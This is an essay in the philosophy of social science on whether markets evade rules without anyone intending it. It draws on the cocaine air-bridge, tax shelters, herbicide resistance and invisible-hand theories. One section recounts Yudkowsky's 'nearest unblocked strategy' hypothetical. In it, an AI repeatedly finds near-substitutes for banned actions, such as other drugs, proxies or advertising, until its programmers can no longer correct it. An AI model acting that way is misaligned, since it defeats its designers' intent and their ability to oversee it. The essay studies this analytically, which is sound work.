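# Is Market Evasion of Rules Mindless When the Participants Intend It?

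## What it means to say that a market evades rules without a mind

Circumventing a rule means reaching the result its makers wanted to prevent, by a route the rule does not cover or does not catch. It includes both legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and it is common in markets. When a government blocks a drug route, a tax scheme or a banking practice, a close substitute often appears. The traffickers, lawyers and bankers who supply the substitutes usually mean to get round the rule, though the process can seem mindless because nobody directs the market as a whole. Whether their intentions explain what the market does or merely accompany it is a question for the philosophy of social science. It also bears on an argument in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers want) that a search process can get round a prohibition without being an agent.

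The cocaine trade of the 1990s illustrates the problem. Colombian traffickers bought coca paste in Peru and Bolivia and flew it home in small aircraft. From the late 1980s until 2001, the United States sponsored an effort to cut this "air bridge", supplying radar and surveillance data so that Andean air forces could force the planes down or shoot at them. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, reports that some pilots moved their flights to the coast and others flew over Brazil, while part of the traffic probably went by river, road and sea. The price of flying one load across the border between Peru and Colombia rose from about $30,000 in 1994 to about $180,000 in 1997. By US government estimates, coca cultivation also fell in Peru, from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,100 in 2000, while it rose in Colombia from 50,900 to 136,200.

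Each pilot who went round by Brazil intended his own detour. A participant's aim for his own business is a local intention. The overall pattern is what the market does as a whole, in this case the new map of routes and fields, and it seems that nobody intended that. Friesendorf describes an industry that "lacks a center of gravity", with many competing groups and easily replaced parts. This description needs some qualification, because the Cali trafficking organisation was probably responsible for most of the flights for a time, and it deliberately increased coca growing in Colombia. Many smaller groups bought Colombian coca because they had no means of flying to Peru. Friesendorf also objects to the popular image of a squeezed balloon whose air moves elsewhere. A fungus destroyed much of the crop in Peru's main coca valley, and the arrest of the Cali leaders in 1995 opened the business to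 newcomers. He concludes only that displacement would probably have been slower and less intense without the air campaign.

Something similar has followed the US strikes on suspected drug boats that began in September 2025. Thirteen months into the campaign, according to Mint's *Why US airstrikes are failing to stop the global cocaine boom*, Colombian navy divers were finding more cocaine in metal modules bolted to the hulls of freighters, and smugglers had shifted shipments to the rivers of the Amazon. Some crews were simply running the same speedboats closer to shore. President Trump said drugs arriving by sea had fallen by 97 percent. But the Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) reports that a US Drug Enforcement Administration assessment, a congressional briefing and interviews with officials indicate that the amount of cocaine entering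 the country has not fallen and that traffickers have adopted new tactics.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The speedboat that hugs the coast is close to a textbook instance of what writers on AI alignment call the nearest unblocked strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer in the field, describes the idea in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a system ranks its options by some criterion and X comes out on top. Its designers dislike X, so they add a penalty P that they think covers everything of that kind. The original criterion still applies, so an option X′ that resembles X but escapes P may well score highly for the same reason X did. The next-best option may therefore be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

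Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it gains the option of giving people heroin. The programmers deduct 100 units of utility whenever the AI administers heroin to humans, so it comes to prefer cocaine. They penalise the known drugs one by one, and it considers researching a drug that is not on the list. When they ban forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise voluntary heroin use. By the end the programmers can no longer edit the system against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

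A utility function U₁ has its best attainable option at X₁. The programmers add a penalty P₁, so that U₂ = U₁ + P₁, and the best option moves to something that looks acceptable. Later, the range of available options widens. The best option under U₂ is now X₂, which differs from X₁ only as much as needed to avoid P₁, and the programmers have to devise P₂. The interval between the patch and the relapse is important to the argument because the patch appears to have worked during that time.

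Yudkowsky expects this to recur when three preconditions hold. First, the system must be a consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions for their consequences, "or is conducting some other search". This other search need only be one that, when blocked at X, may happen upon a similar X′ that fits the criterion which originally promoted X. Second, the domain must be rich enough that the designers cannot be certain of having described every relevant neighbour of X. In tic-tac-toe they can ban the centre square and then check that no other square plays almost the same part, but nobody can check all the chemicals and tricks that work roughly as heroin does. Third, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value in the domain. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers do not need a growing list of patches to say which final positions count as winning.

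The word "or" in the first precondition extends the argument beyond agents. In the discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky goes a little further, suggesting that the problem arises from "consequentialism and/or bounded maximizing", that is, from taking the best available option. A process could do that without representing the prohibition or wishing to defeat it.

Yudkowsky's evidence that such evasion happens comes from human behaviour. Some economic actors expect no legal or social penalty as long as they obey the letter of the law. When a law forbids one of their high-yield strategies, he writes, the result is very often a similar strategy that barely evades the new wording. He takes this to illustrate that the argument applies in practice to at least some "pseudo-economic agents (humans)". He names no law or industry, however, and he warns at the start of the passage that humans obeying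 the law "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms".

The warning deserves more attention than he gives it. A smuggler or a tax adviser meets the first precondition through its first half, because he knows the prohibition, thinks about where it stops, and picks a plan for its consequences. His finding X′ is evidence about consequentialists, but it does not test the other half of the precondition, the search that nobody conducts. One could answer that the market as a whole is the searcher, and that no one conducts that search. The entry does not make this argument, since it speaks of individual actors. The argument is also awkward for an example meant to show that evasion needs no intelligent evader, because the market contains thousands of people looking for gaps, and they may be doing all of the searching.

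### Three senses of "mindless"

"Mindless" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, a pattern of evasion is mindless if it is unplanned, meaning that no person or organisation both intends the overall pattern and has the power to bring it about. Individual participants may still be cunning in how they evade the rule. A stronger claim is that the pattern is intention-independent, meaning that it would arise even if no participant intended to get round the rule. The strongest is that the process is mind-free, meaning that nothing with a mind takes part in it. A mind-free process is also unplanned and intention-independent. But an intention-independent pattern can still be planned, since a cartel boss might plan a shift of routes that would have happened without him.

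The air bridge was largely unplanned, with the reservation about the Cali organisation, and it was plainly not mind-free. It is an open question whether it was intention-independent. The small groups who bought local coca because they owned no aircraft are evidence that it was, since their contribution to the new map did not depend on any wish to dodge Peruvian fighters. But some pilots did pay attention to the radar, which counts against this view.

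When a population of weeds becomes resistant to a herbicide, no mind is involved on the evading side. The farmer imposes the prohibition, and plants that happen to carry a resistance mutation survive it and set seed.

Paul Daugerdas, a tax lawyer who headed the Chicago office of the law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist, belongs at the other end, and his conduct is not mindless in any of the three senses. The Department of Justice's *Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorneys, BDO Seidman Accountants, and Bankers Charged* summarises the indictment, which alleged that he and his associates sold a tax shelter called "Short Sales" from at least 1994 to at least 1999, "Short Options Strategy" from at least 1998 to at least 2000, and two more, "Swaps" and "HOMER", from 2001. Prosecutors alleged that the group drafted documents that misdescribed the clients' motives in order to deceive the Internal Revenue Service (IRS),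 the US tax authority. According to DeBlis Law, a law firm, a jury convicted Daugerdas at a second trial, after his first conviction was overturned because a juror had lied about her background. Daugerdas had the local intention and also planned the whole series of products, at least within his own practice.

When there are many such lawyers, evasion can be planned within each firm but unplanned across the industry. In December 1999 the IRS acted against a shelter known as BOSS, which used the rules on corporate distributions to inflate the recorded cost of a client's shares and so create a paper loss. Tax Notes' *IRS Attacks More Shelters* (2000) reports that eight months later the agency had to move against similar schemes, which the IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000) calls "other similar transactions". Each of these schemes had designers, but nobody need have designed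 the supply of them as a whole. Anyone who claims that evasion is mindless therefore has to specify whether they mean the firm or the industry.

### Two accounts of the same pattern

According to the selection-based account, a market circumvents a rule because some practices survive and spread under it better than others. This explanation does not depend on the participants' intentions, even if they do intend to evade the rule. Suppose smugglers choose routes for various reasons, such as having a cousin on the river, finding a cheap boat or disliking flying. The air force brings down planes on the direct route. Operators who happened to use the river keep their cargo, have money for the next load and attract imitators. After a year most of the cargo travels by river, though nobody chose the river to avoid the air force. The account requires variety among the practices, a rule that removes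 some of them more often than others, and a way for the surviving practices to spread.

On the aggregated-intention account, a market's evasion is the sum of many people's deliberate local decisions. A pilot hears about the shootings and demands six times the old fee, or flies by way of Brazil. His employer, facing the new price, sends the next load by boat. The routes change because many people changed their plans in response to the same threat, and although no one planned the overall pattern, somebody intended nearly every part of it. Victor Fleischer, a law professor, gives a similar account of finance and tax in the abstract reproduced by TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). He calls regulatory arbitrage a planning technique in which the parties restructure a deal to exploit the gap between its economics and its regulatory treatment. Both accounts have a long history in the literature on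 invisible-hand explanation, and they can be combined, since people may devise detours deliberately while enforcement determines which detours last.

A record of traffic moving from one route to another can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict it. This is easy to miss because the usual vocabulary already implies a chooser. Layne, Bruen and colleagues (2001), in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999*, count an operation as a deterrent if it displaces smugglers from a "previously preferred" route to a less desirable one. Shipment counts can show that traffic moved, but other evidence is needed to show that the same smugglers moved, and against their preference.

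It helps to know whether the old operators changed their practice or new operators with different practices replaced them. Both happened with the air bridge. The order of events also helps, because selection has to wait for losses, whereas a person can act on a warning. Friesendorf mentions one trafficking ring that may have grown coca in Colombia as early as the late 1980s to prepare for cuts in supply from Peru and Bolivia. He also cites reports that smuggling flights rose sharply when Peru suspended its shoot-down policy for about a month in late 1995. A rebound that fast suggests that people were following the news. He quotes an estimate by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that has worked on US drug policy, that interdiction rates averaging 13 percent between March and November 1995 deterred another 64 percent of flights. If that were right, most of the change came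 from flights that nobody had to stop. But other scholars have harshly criticized the institute's drug reports, and nobody knows the true number of flights. A defender of selection could also say that the deterred pilots were copying colleagues whose methods had survived.

Whether a substitute existed before the block does not show whether anyone intended the evasion. For weeds, researchers can check whether resistance came before the herbicide. Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel (2013), in *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides*, obtained usable DNA from 685 dried specimens of blackgrass, all collected before the relevant herbicides came on sale, and found a resistance mutation in one plant from 1888. The herbicide cannot have prompted that mutation. *Multiple modes of convergent adaptation in the spread of glyphosate-resistant Amaranthus tuberculatus*, a study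 of a different weed, found populations in which resistance had arisen anew as well as populations to which it had spread, and no plant intended either. Smugglers, however, used rivers before anyone closed the air bridge and could still choose the river deliberately afterwards.

Testimony seems to be more direct evidence. Juan Cordoba, a Colombian who has smuggled drugs, told the reporter in Mint that a single run can pay 180 million pesos, about $54,000, and that people accept the risk for the money. But traffickers do not document how they adapt to enforcement, as Friesendorf points out, while tax promoters leave opinion letters and marketing material. Even a full confession could show only that a participant meant to get around the rule. That is compatible with the selection-based account, on which the pattern did not depend on the intention. The most important test is therefore a comparison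 with cases where the intention is missing but the rule still constrains what people can do.

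## Philosophical analysis of selection and combined intentions

The selection-based account and the aggregated-intention account are both what philosophers call invisible-hand explanations. Such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed could have arisen without a designer. Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, described such patterns in 1767 as the result of human action but not of human design, and the economist Friedrich Hayek later used the phrase as an essay title. *Spontaneous Order Analysis and Anthropology* (Cronk, 1988) gives the market and the common law as examples, and contrasts them with central economic plans and statutes.

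Dayer-Tieffenbach (2011), in *Invisible-hand Explanations*, begins with an example from John Millar, another Scottish writer of the eighteenth century. Slavery had largely disappeared from Western Europe by the late Middle Ages, and Millar thought this happened because owners separately gave it up, each for the sake of his own land. In his account, conquest brought in more slaves than the owners could keep close to their houses. Those who lived far away worked less because nobody watched them, and eventually it cost less to pay workers for what they produced than to coerce them. Some of the history may well be wrong, but the form of the explanation is clear. It treats the owners as calculating, but it doesn't require a king or the Church to abolish slavery, or the owners to agree to end it. An invisible-hand explanation of smuggling would likewise need no cartel boss or pact among traffickers,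 and it would leave open whether the smugglers mean to evade the law.

Nozick (1994), who coined the term "invisible-hand explanation", distinguishes two types of process in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*. Filtering processes eliminate everything that does not fit a certain pattern. In equilibrium processes, each part adjusts to its local conditions and so changes the conditions of its neighbours, until the adjustments produce a pattern. The air bridge could have involved both. Fighters that bring down aircraft on the direct route are a filter. A trafficker who switches to river boats because pilots have become expensive is adjusting, and if enough traffickers do the same, boats become expensive too and the next trafficker has to consider the coast. Nozick adds that one group's adjustments can be the filter that another group faces. For example, large organisations that bid up the price of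 boats might drive small ones out of the business without using violence.

The distinction between filters and adjustments is not the same as that between selection and intentions to evade, because a person who adjusts may be aiming at something quite different from the pattern that results. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) recounts Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which 35 white and 35 black residents start at random places along a line of houses. Each wants only that his own colour should not be in the minority among his nearest neighbours, and if it is, he moves to the nearest house where it would not be. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied and the line consists of six segregated clusters. Every move is deliberate, though no resident need want segregation. An equilibrium process therefore supports the aggregated-intention account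 of evasion only if the people who adjust are trying to get round the rule.

### How a banned good keeps reaching its buyers

*Invisible-hand explanations* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1978) distinguishes two kinds of such explanations. In Curren's summary, an aggregate explanation shows how a pattern emerged from the scattered actions of many individuals who neither foresaw nor intended it. A functional-evolutionary explanation shows why the pattern continues to exist and is widespread. It describes a large evolutionary mechanism that selects from the social practices of a given time and passes on those best adapted to their roles.

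An aggregate explanation of how people keep supplying cocaine despite the ban would begin before the shoot-downs, with what growers, pilots and traffickers each wanted and believed, and proceed in stages. Pilots learn of the danger and raise their fees, traffickers compare the fee with the price of a boat, and other traffickers see cargo moving by river and can copy the method. Curren argues that the explanation must also include the principles that lead from one stage to the next. He proposes ordinary principles of rationality, for instance that a person who wants something and believes an action is the best way to get it will normally take that action. A complete account of how growing moved to Colombia must also include outside facts, such as the fungus that attacked Peruvian coca, which no trafficker's choice explains.

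A functional-evolutionary explanation of the same trade is difficult to give if, like Ullmann-Margalit, one understands the function of a practice as its contribution to the smooth survival of its society. Social scientists have often explained practices by purposes that belong to no individual, and *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* cites Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. But it is hard to see what the cocaine trade contributes to the survival of Colombia or the United States. One can repair the explanation by applying it to businesses instead of societies. The river route keeps a trafficking business solvent, and businesses that use it outlast those that do not. This selection-based account still holds that practices survive because of their effects, but it no longer holds that surviving practices are good for society.

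The two kinds are easy to confuse. A later paper, *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997), argues that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners do so because they fail to distinguish the aggregative model from the evolutionary one. Someone who writes about smuggling can make a similar mistake by inferring that new routes are well adapted to enforcement because nobody planned them. Uncoordinated people can also end up with a bad set of routes.

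A trade can also persist without selection, in which better methods drive out worse ones. Curren proposes to explain persistence by describing the roles in a system and how each passes its product to the next, then showing why enough people keep filling them. In the cocaine trade, the roles include growers, processors, carriers and wholesalers. The carriers' incentive is money, since by Juan Cordoba's account a single run can pay about $54,000. If a small share of the boatmen on a poor coast will take the risk for that pay, and that share is enough to carry the cargo, the supply continues even though the navy keeps stopping crews.

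Curren's own example is handguns, which were controlled rather than banned. As he describes American law in the 1980s, manufacturers and dealers could sell handguns only if they were registered, yet many murders involved guns that the police could not trace to the person who fired them. He attributes the supply to people who buy a gun because they fear crime and then hide it badly, and to burglars who steal it. The resulting violence creates more fear, which leads people to buy more guns. Police investigators in New Orleans told him that in nine out of ten cases of handgun crime the user was not the lawful owner, though he had not seen the studies behind this figure. The householders supply the illegal market without wanting to defeat registration, and a burglar may only want something he can sell. Criminals do prefer a gun that is not in their own name, so some buyers on the illegal market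 intend to avoid the rule. But much of the supply would probably exist without that intention, so the pattern is a better candidate for being intention-independent than most of what happened on the air bridge.

### Curren's objection to selection

Curren thinks functional-evolutionary explanation has no separate place in social science. He first challenges the assumption that a practice has a social function. Handgun murders form a stable pattern that does society no good, and people, unlike body tissue, can act to suit themselves whatever society requires. He adds that a practice with a function today may not have had the same function when it began. These objections count against Ullmann-Margalit's version, but not against the selection-based account of evasion, which claims only that some ways of smuggling goods or sheltering income last longer than others.

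Curren's next argument does affect it. Selection requires a varied stock of candidates, and Curren doubts that societies usually have one. Inherited dispositions restrict the arrangements that people will adopt, and people can also work out that an arrangement will fail "without having tried and suffered the consequences". He calls both preselection. The air bridge may be an example. If the disputed estimate of deterrence that Friesendorf quotes is anywhere near right, pilots and their employers gave up the route far more often than the air force removed anyone from it.

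Preselection reduces the role of selection but doesn't eliminate it. A trafficker can tell that flying past a radar station is a bad idea, but he may be unable to find out which of several rivers has an honest police commander. Evaders who lack such information have to experiment, and some of them fail. Curren himself concludes only that one may assume diversity selectively, after examining the history.

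The last, more ambitious argument is that selection explains nothing by itself, even if there really were several candidates and all but one disappeared because they worked badly. Curren argues that, in an important sense, what happened to the others is irrelevant to the survivor, which had a constitution that withstood the pressures. How it came to have that constitution still needs explaining. Either people going about their private business produced it without anyone controlling the result, which is an aggregate explanation, or somebody planned it, in which case there is no invisible hand. Selection therefore stands in for one of two familiar mechanisms, aggregated action or deliberate design.

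This argument proves too much. The blackgrass plant from 1888 owed its resistance to a mutation. But mutation only partly explains why a field that farmers have sprayed for years is full of resistant plants. The field is also full of them because the spray killed the others. How one survivor got its features is a different question from why the population consists of such survivors. Likewise, a full account of how one trafficker came to use the river, because he had a cousin there, does not explain why most of the cocaine now travels by river.

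Curren also makes a weaker claim, that an invisible-hand explanation by selection is a special class of aggregate explanation. This still seems right for markets, because the filter itself consists of actions, such as a fighter pilot's shots or a lender's refusal of credit. But it does not show that the aggregated-intention account is correct. That account concerns intentions to get round the rule, and the actions that add up to a pattern may have quite different aims, as the householders' and burglars' actions do.

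### Foresight without power

In a footnote that bears more directly on smugglers and tax lawyers, Curren corrects Ullmann-Margalit's stipulation that participants neither foresee nor intend the overall pattern. Taken literally, the stipulation would disqualify many markets. One trader may foresee that the price of beets will rise to a certain level, and another may even try to make it do so. Because neither has any real power over the price, their foresight and effort are irrelevant to the explanation. It is enough to require that no individual or collective has all three of power, effort and foresight.

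On this criterion, a trafficker can foresee and want cocaine to keep reaching the United States by other routes without being a planner, because his own few loads make no difference to the overall flow. The Cali organisation is a harder case, since it tried to expand Colombian coca growing and had considerable power at its height. Nozick also allows for widespread intention. In a footnote, he imagines a theory on which everyone aims at a pattern, but the actions they take because of this aim either do not produce it or produce it in a way that nobody had in mind.

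The emphasis on power avoids a problem that arises when ignorance is the test. Dayer-Tieffenbach shows that whether a result counts as unintended depends on how finely one describes it. In an example she takes from another philosopher, someone who drives a nail into wood does not intend the exact arrangement of fibres around the nail. By that standard almost every result is unintended. No trafficker intended that Colombia should have 136,200 hectares of coca in 2000, but thousands of people may have intended that cocaine keep arriving in spite of the law. The claim that nobody intended the overall pattern is therefore too easy to establish under the detailed description and perhaps false under the broad one. Whether anybody could have brought the pattern about depends much less on the wording.

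The planner may be someone outside the market. Nozick considers institutions whose designers arrange incentives so that people will produce a certain pattern, which the designers can see but the people inside cannot. A government that closed one smuggling route to push the traffic onto another would have planned the displacement, whatever the smugglers thought they were doing.

### Practices whose users do not know why they work

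Curren's argument relies heavily on people's ability to see what will work, so it is weakest where a practice works for reasons its users do not know. Dayer-Tieffenbach quotes Bernard Mandeville, who wrote in the 1720s that we often credit to genius what is due to "the experience of many generations". Participants in the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people, wanted rain, but the sociologist Robert Merton suggested that the ceremonies reinforced the group's identity by bringing its scattered members together. Participants who hoped for rain did not choose the ceremony for this effect, and could not have rejected a rival ceremony for lacking it.

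Curren asks whether the rain ceremonies triumphed over competing practices that were worse at holding people together. He is right that we cannot assume they did. But his objection is about evidence, and it does not show that selection would explain nothing if the evidence existed. Suppose that there were such rivals and that the groups which practised them broke up. The participants' intentions would then explain why they held the ceremonies, while the break-up of the other groups would explain why the remaining groups have ceremonies that hold people together.

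Nozick describes a case in which selection takes the place of calculation. Animals may prefer a reward now to a reward later because the future is uncertain and those that discounted it left more descendants, although none of them could calculate a probability. Humans can calculate, so if they inherit the same impatience, they may discount the future twice, once by disposition and again by deliberate calculation. The suggestion is speculative, but it coherently presents a selected disposition and a deliberate judgment as separate causes that push in the same direction. Finding the judgment therefore does not show that the disposition has no effect.

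The same could happen in a market. Suppose some hauliers set out on Sundays by custom, because Saturday is market day, and border patrols happen to be thin on Sundays. These hauliers lose fewer loads and prosper, and newcomers copy whatever prosperous hauliers do. After some years nearly all the contraband crosses on Sundays. Each step is an action with a reason behind it, as Curren could say, but none of these reasons has anything to do with the patrols, and without the patrols the contraband would have gone on crossing all week. His general argument against selection therefore fails, although anyone who invokes selection still has to show that rival practices existed and that people had not already ruled them out.

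### Selection held in reserve

Most people who evade rules for a living know why their methods work. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested in 1996 that selection can still contribute to the explanation, through what he called virtual selection. Such a mechanism explains a pattern's resilience because it would operate if the pattern began to fail, even if it has never operated. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, describes this as explaining why patterns are robust and reliable, "not necessarily why they emerged or have been sustained".

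Suppose every smuggler on the river is there because he thought about the fighters and decided against flying. There has been no selection, since nobody has lost a plane. If some smugglers then grew careless and started to fly again, they would lose their aircraft, and the cargo would eventually return to the river. The smugglers' intentions produced the pattern, and the losses that would follow a return to flying make it stable. Similarly, a hospital's backup generator explains why a power cut would not leave the wards dark for long, although it does not explain why the lights are on tonight.

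This partly answers a familiar complaint about functional explanations, that they assume an unseen selecting mechanism that turns out not to exist. An explanation of resilience does not require that any selection has yet occurred. Pettit uses the same idea to defend extending rational choice theory, which treats behaviour as the best means to a person's ends, beyond economic behaviour. Ferejohn (2003), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1*, reports Pettit's view that the theory cannot give genuine causal accounts of action, because people reason their way to action in the concepts of their own culture. But calculation, like selection, can be held in reserve. A bank's staff might book loans in a certain way merely because they always have, and start thinking about the regulations only when this becomes expensive.

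A claim about what would happen needs its own evidence. The losses have to be heavy enough to remove careless operators faster than others join them. At a constant 13 percent chance of interception, the average rate in the estimate that Friesendorf quotes, about half of the pilots would still be in business after five flights, and a sixfold rise in fees might have attracted replacements. The survivors also need an alternative to use. Smugglers have rivers, which exist whether or not anyone is trying to avoid the air force. The BOSS tax shelter is different, because its paper loss came from a contrived corporate distribution, and it is hard to imagine people stumbling on such a transaction with no thought of tax. Cronk holds that a convincing invisible-hand explanation must not suppose that the participants have unusual abilities. The invention of a shelter does not fit this requirement well,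 though its spread among advisers who copy one another may. Virtual selection is therefore much more plausible for smuggling routes than for legal devices that only a specialist could construct.

### Constraint in place of psychology

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn gave the environment a larger role in "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994), which Protevi explains step by step in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016). They argue that rational choice theory need not describe what goes on in anyone's head. Where people occupy positions under strong constraints, their interests can be deduced from those positions, and replacing the individuals would not change the pattern. Their main example is the firm. Economists predict that competing firms will maximise profit, and many different beliefs and desires inside a firm could lead to that behaviour. In such cases the environment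 selects for psychologies compatible with the constraints, an idea that the economists Armen Alchian and Edith Penrose had debated in the 1950s.

Imagine a law that caps the interest banks may pay on deposits. Banks that don't find another way to reward depositors will lose them to rivals that do. Some directors may despise the cap, and others may never have thought about its purpose. After several years, most surviving banks will be ones that found another reward, and someone who knew only the law and the state of competition could have predicted this. If directors with different motives act alike, and banks that act otherwise go out of business, the directors' motives are a poor guide to what the industry does.

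According to Protevi, Satz and Ferejohn accept that people have mental states and reject a radical externalism on which beliefs and desires are only posits that observers use to predict behaviour. They also agree that a structural explanation must be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do, though they think the individual account cannot simply replace the structural one. In their view, psychological explanations are sometimes redundant or misleadingly concrete. They also warn against inferring a theory of human psychology from behaviour under pressure. An observer who watched the banks get round the cap would have no good reason to conclude that each director was a calculating evader.

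Satz and Ferejohn themselves limit the claim. In a sentence Protevi quotes, they call rational choice theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". Much of the evasion market is not so constrained. At $54,000 a run, smuggling leaves room for careless or sentimental operators as well as efficient ones, so predicting what they will do requires knowing something about them. A promoter of tax shelters could have continued to practise ordinary tax law, while a firm on the edge of bankruptcy has no such option. Competitive pressure is also a better explanation of why some method of evasion emerges than of which method does. A bank could keep its depositors in several ways, and its choice may depend on who its lawyers are.

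### How mindless each position makes the market

All of these philosophers allow that evasion can be unplanned. For Nozick and Ullmann-Margalit, an explanation is an invisible-hand one because it involves no designer. On Curren's criterion, a pattern is unplanned even when participants foresee it and work for it, as long as none of them has the power to produce it. He applies this condition to collectives too, so a cartel that could act as one would count as a planner. Pettit has written separately on what makes a group an agent.

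These accounts differ over whether evasion is intention-independent. Aggregate explanation leaves the question open, because the individual actions behind the pattern may or may not be aimed at getting around the rule. A filter supports intention-independence only if the practices it selects from would have existed without people looking for gaps in the rule. Preselection counts against intention-independence, since a pilot who gives up the direct route before anyone shoots at him is using what he knows about the prohibition. On Pettit's view, intentions can be the actual cause of a pattern that selection would restore if those intentions lapsed. This comes close to intention-independence, but restoring an existing pattern takes less than creating one, and the difference is large for an elaborate tax shelter. Satz and Ferejohn provide good grounds for calling evasion intention-independent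 among firms under severe competition, but weak grounds where profits are high.

None of these positions makes a market mindless. Even the strongest filter works on the practices of people who have reasons for what they do, and Satz and Ferejohn explicitly include mental states in their account. Selection among weeds sprayed with a herbicide is mindless, and Nozick's definition of an invisible-hand explanation covers it because he includes evolutionary explanations of organisms' traits. *Off the Hinges of Custom* (1988), a Yale dissertation, defines the term more narrowly, as an explanation by the unintended outcome of social interaction, and excludes biological evolution.

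## Models of selection without intention

In 1939 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by applying a rule of thumb to the full cost of production, not in the way textbooks suppose. In the following decade Richard Lester argued that the textbook theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in its terms. Fritz Machlup replied that they do, and that the theory is therefore right. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) quotes the economist Armen Alchian, who later called both positions irrelevant. He thought a theory of what markets do could be correct whatever the people in them were thinking.

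Alchian argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm cannot identify the action that will earn the most, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. It does not need to, because firms that make some profit survive, whether through reasoning or luck, and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everybody loafs. On this view, a smuggling business lasts as long as its loads pay for its losses, whether or not its owner has studied the patrols.

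### Travellers on random roads

To show how much selection can do alone, Alchian temporarily assumes away all foresight and motivation. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, because everyone else will have run out of petrol. An observer might call the travellers on that road wise, though they were only lucky. Then somebody moves the petrol to another road. The cars stranded there start up again, those on the first road stop, and the pattern of travel changes "although none of the travelers had changed his particular path".

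If police, rather than empty tanks, stop the travellers, this becomes a model of circumvention. Traffic disappears from the road the authorities have closed and appears on one they have left open. A record of the traffic would look like clever evasion, even though no traveller knows that any road is closed. The overall pattern therefore does not depend on anyone intending it. Alchian also gives an example that involves no minds, in which plants grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

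The result depends on three features of the story that a real market may lack. First, some travellers must already be on the road the petrol moves to. Second, stranded travellers must remain ready to set off again. A boatman who has lost his customers to the airlines may be ready to return, but a pilot shot down by the air force will not be. Third, each traveller must keep to his road, because if travellers chose a new road at random every morning, one day's survivors would be spread across all the roads the next.

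Levallois notes that critics of Alchian saw this last condition as a serious weakness, because he never made clear what plays the part of genes in a firm and keeps its behaviour the same over time. According to Garcia Gojon's student conference paper, *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (2023), Sidney Winter complained in his 1964 dissertation on economic natural selection that Alchian had not distinguished actions from rules of action. A smuggler who goes by river this month because he tossed a coin takes the same action as one who owns a riverboat, but only the second is likely to go by river next month, so only his survival does much to keep the traffic there. Boats, contacts and family ties can make smugglers' behaviour persist, but it is less obvious what would do so for a bank that can rewrite a contract in an afternoon.

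The model also does not explain why the substitute should be the unblocked strategy nearest to the blocked one. Pure selection among random practices predicts only that traffic will move to some open road. Travellers who scatter at random over all the roads will be found wherever the petrol is, which may be on the far side of the city from the old route.

### Why asking people may not settle it

Alchian argued that a prediction about a population of firms can be correct even if the evidence shows that no single firm changed, and this applies directly to evasion. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says that he has not adjusted his workforce. They may all be telling the truth. The average ratio of labour to capital still falls, because firms that happened to use less labour relative to their capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely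 to survive. He wrote that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary".

For the same reason, a smuggler's confession that he took to the river because of the fighters does not show that the traffic would otherwise have stayed in the air. But Alchian's model does not show that the traffic would have moved without foresight either. It shows only that such a pattern could arise that way, and Alchian says he is not claiming that foresight is absent. Whether a given market would have produced the pattern without foresight depends on how varied its practices were and how heavy the losses were.

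Long survival is poor evidence of skill, too. Alchian borrows an illustration from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a trafficking family that has stayed in business for thirty years may be good at anticipating enforcement, or it may be one of the few left by chance out of many that started. People who study smuggling rarely know how many families started, so they usually can't tell which explanation is right.

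Alchian also claims that when the future is uncertain, intelligent people with good evidence will still disagree, and their choices taken together may be indistinguishable from a random set. This seems to me too strong for many cases of evasion. It is plausible for traffickers guessing which river has an honest police commander, but much less plausible when the air force announces that it will shoot at aircraft, because nearly everyone will respond to that news in the same way. Pilots with foresight would have abandoned the direct route, whereas many would have stayed on it if they had chosen at random.

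### What imitation and trial and error add

After showing what luck can do, Alchian restores two kinds of purposeful behaviour, the first of which is imitation. People look at successful firms, notice what they have in common and copy it, partly because they have no better way to decide and partly because following custom gives them an excuse if things go wrong. Conventional mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets may be copies of past successes that nobody now remembers. Copying also produces novelty, because a firm that copies a rival badly may acquire a feature it never sought. If that feature helps, others copy it.

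Imperfect copying, unlike the random roads, can produce evasions that closely resemble what the authorities banned. Suppose someone tries to reproduce last year's successful shipment and gets one detail wrong. If the new rule happens to cover the original but not the variant, the variant survives. The people who copy want to make money and have a reason for what they do, so the process is not mind-free, but none of them needs to know which detail mattered or that there was a rule.

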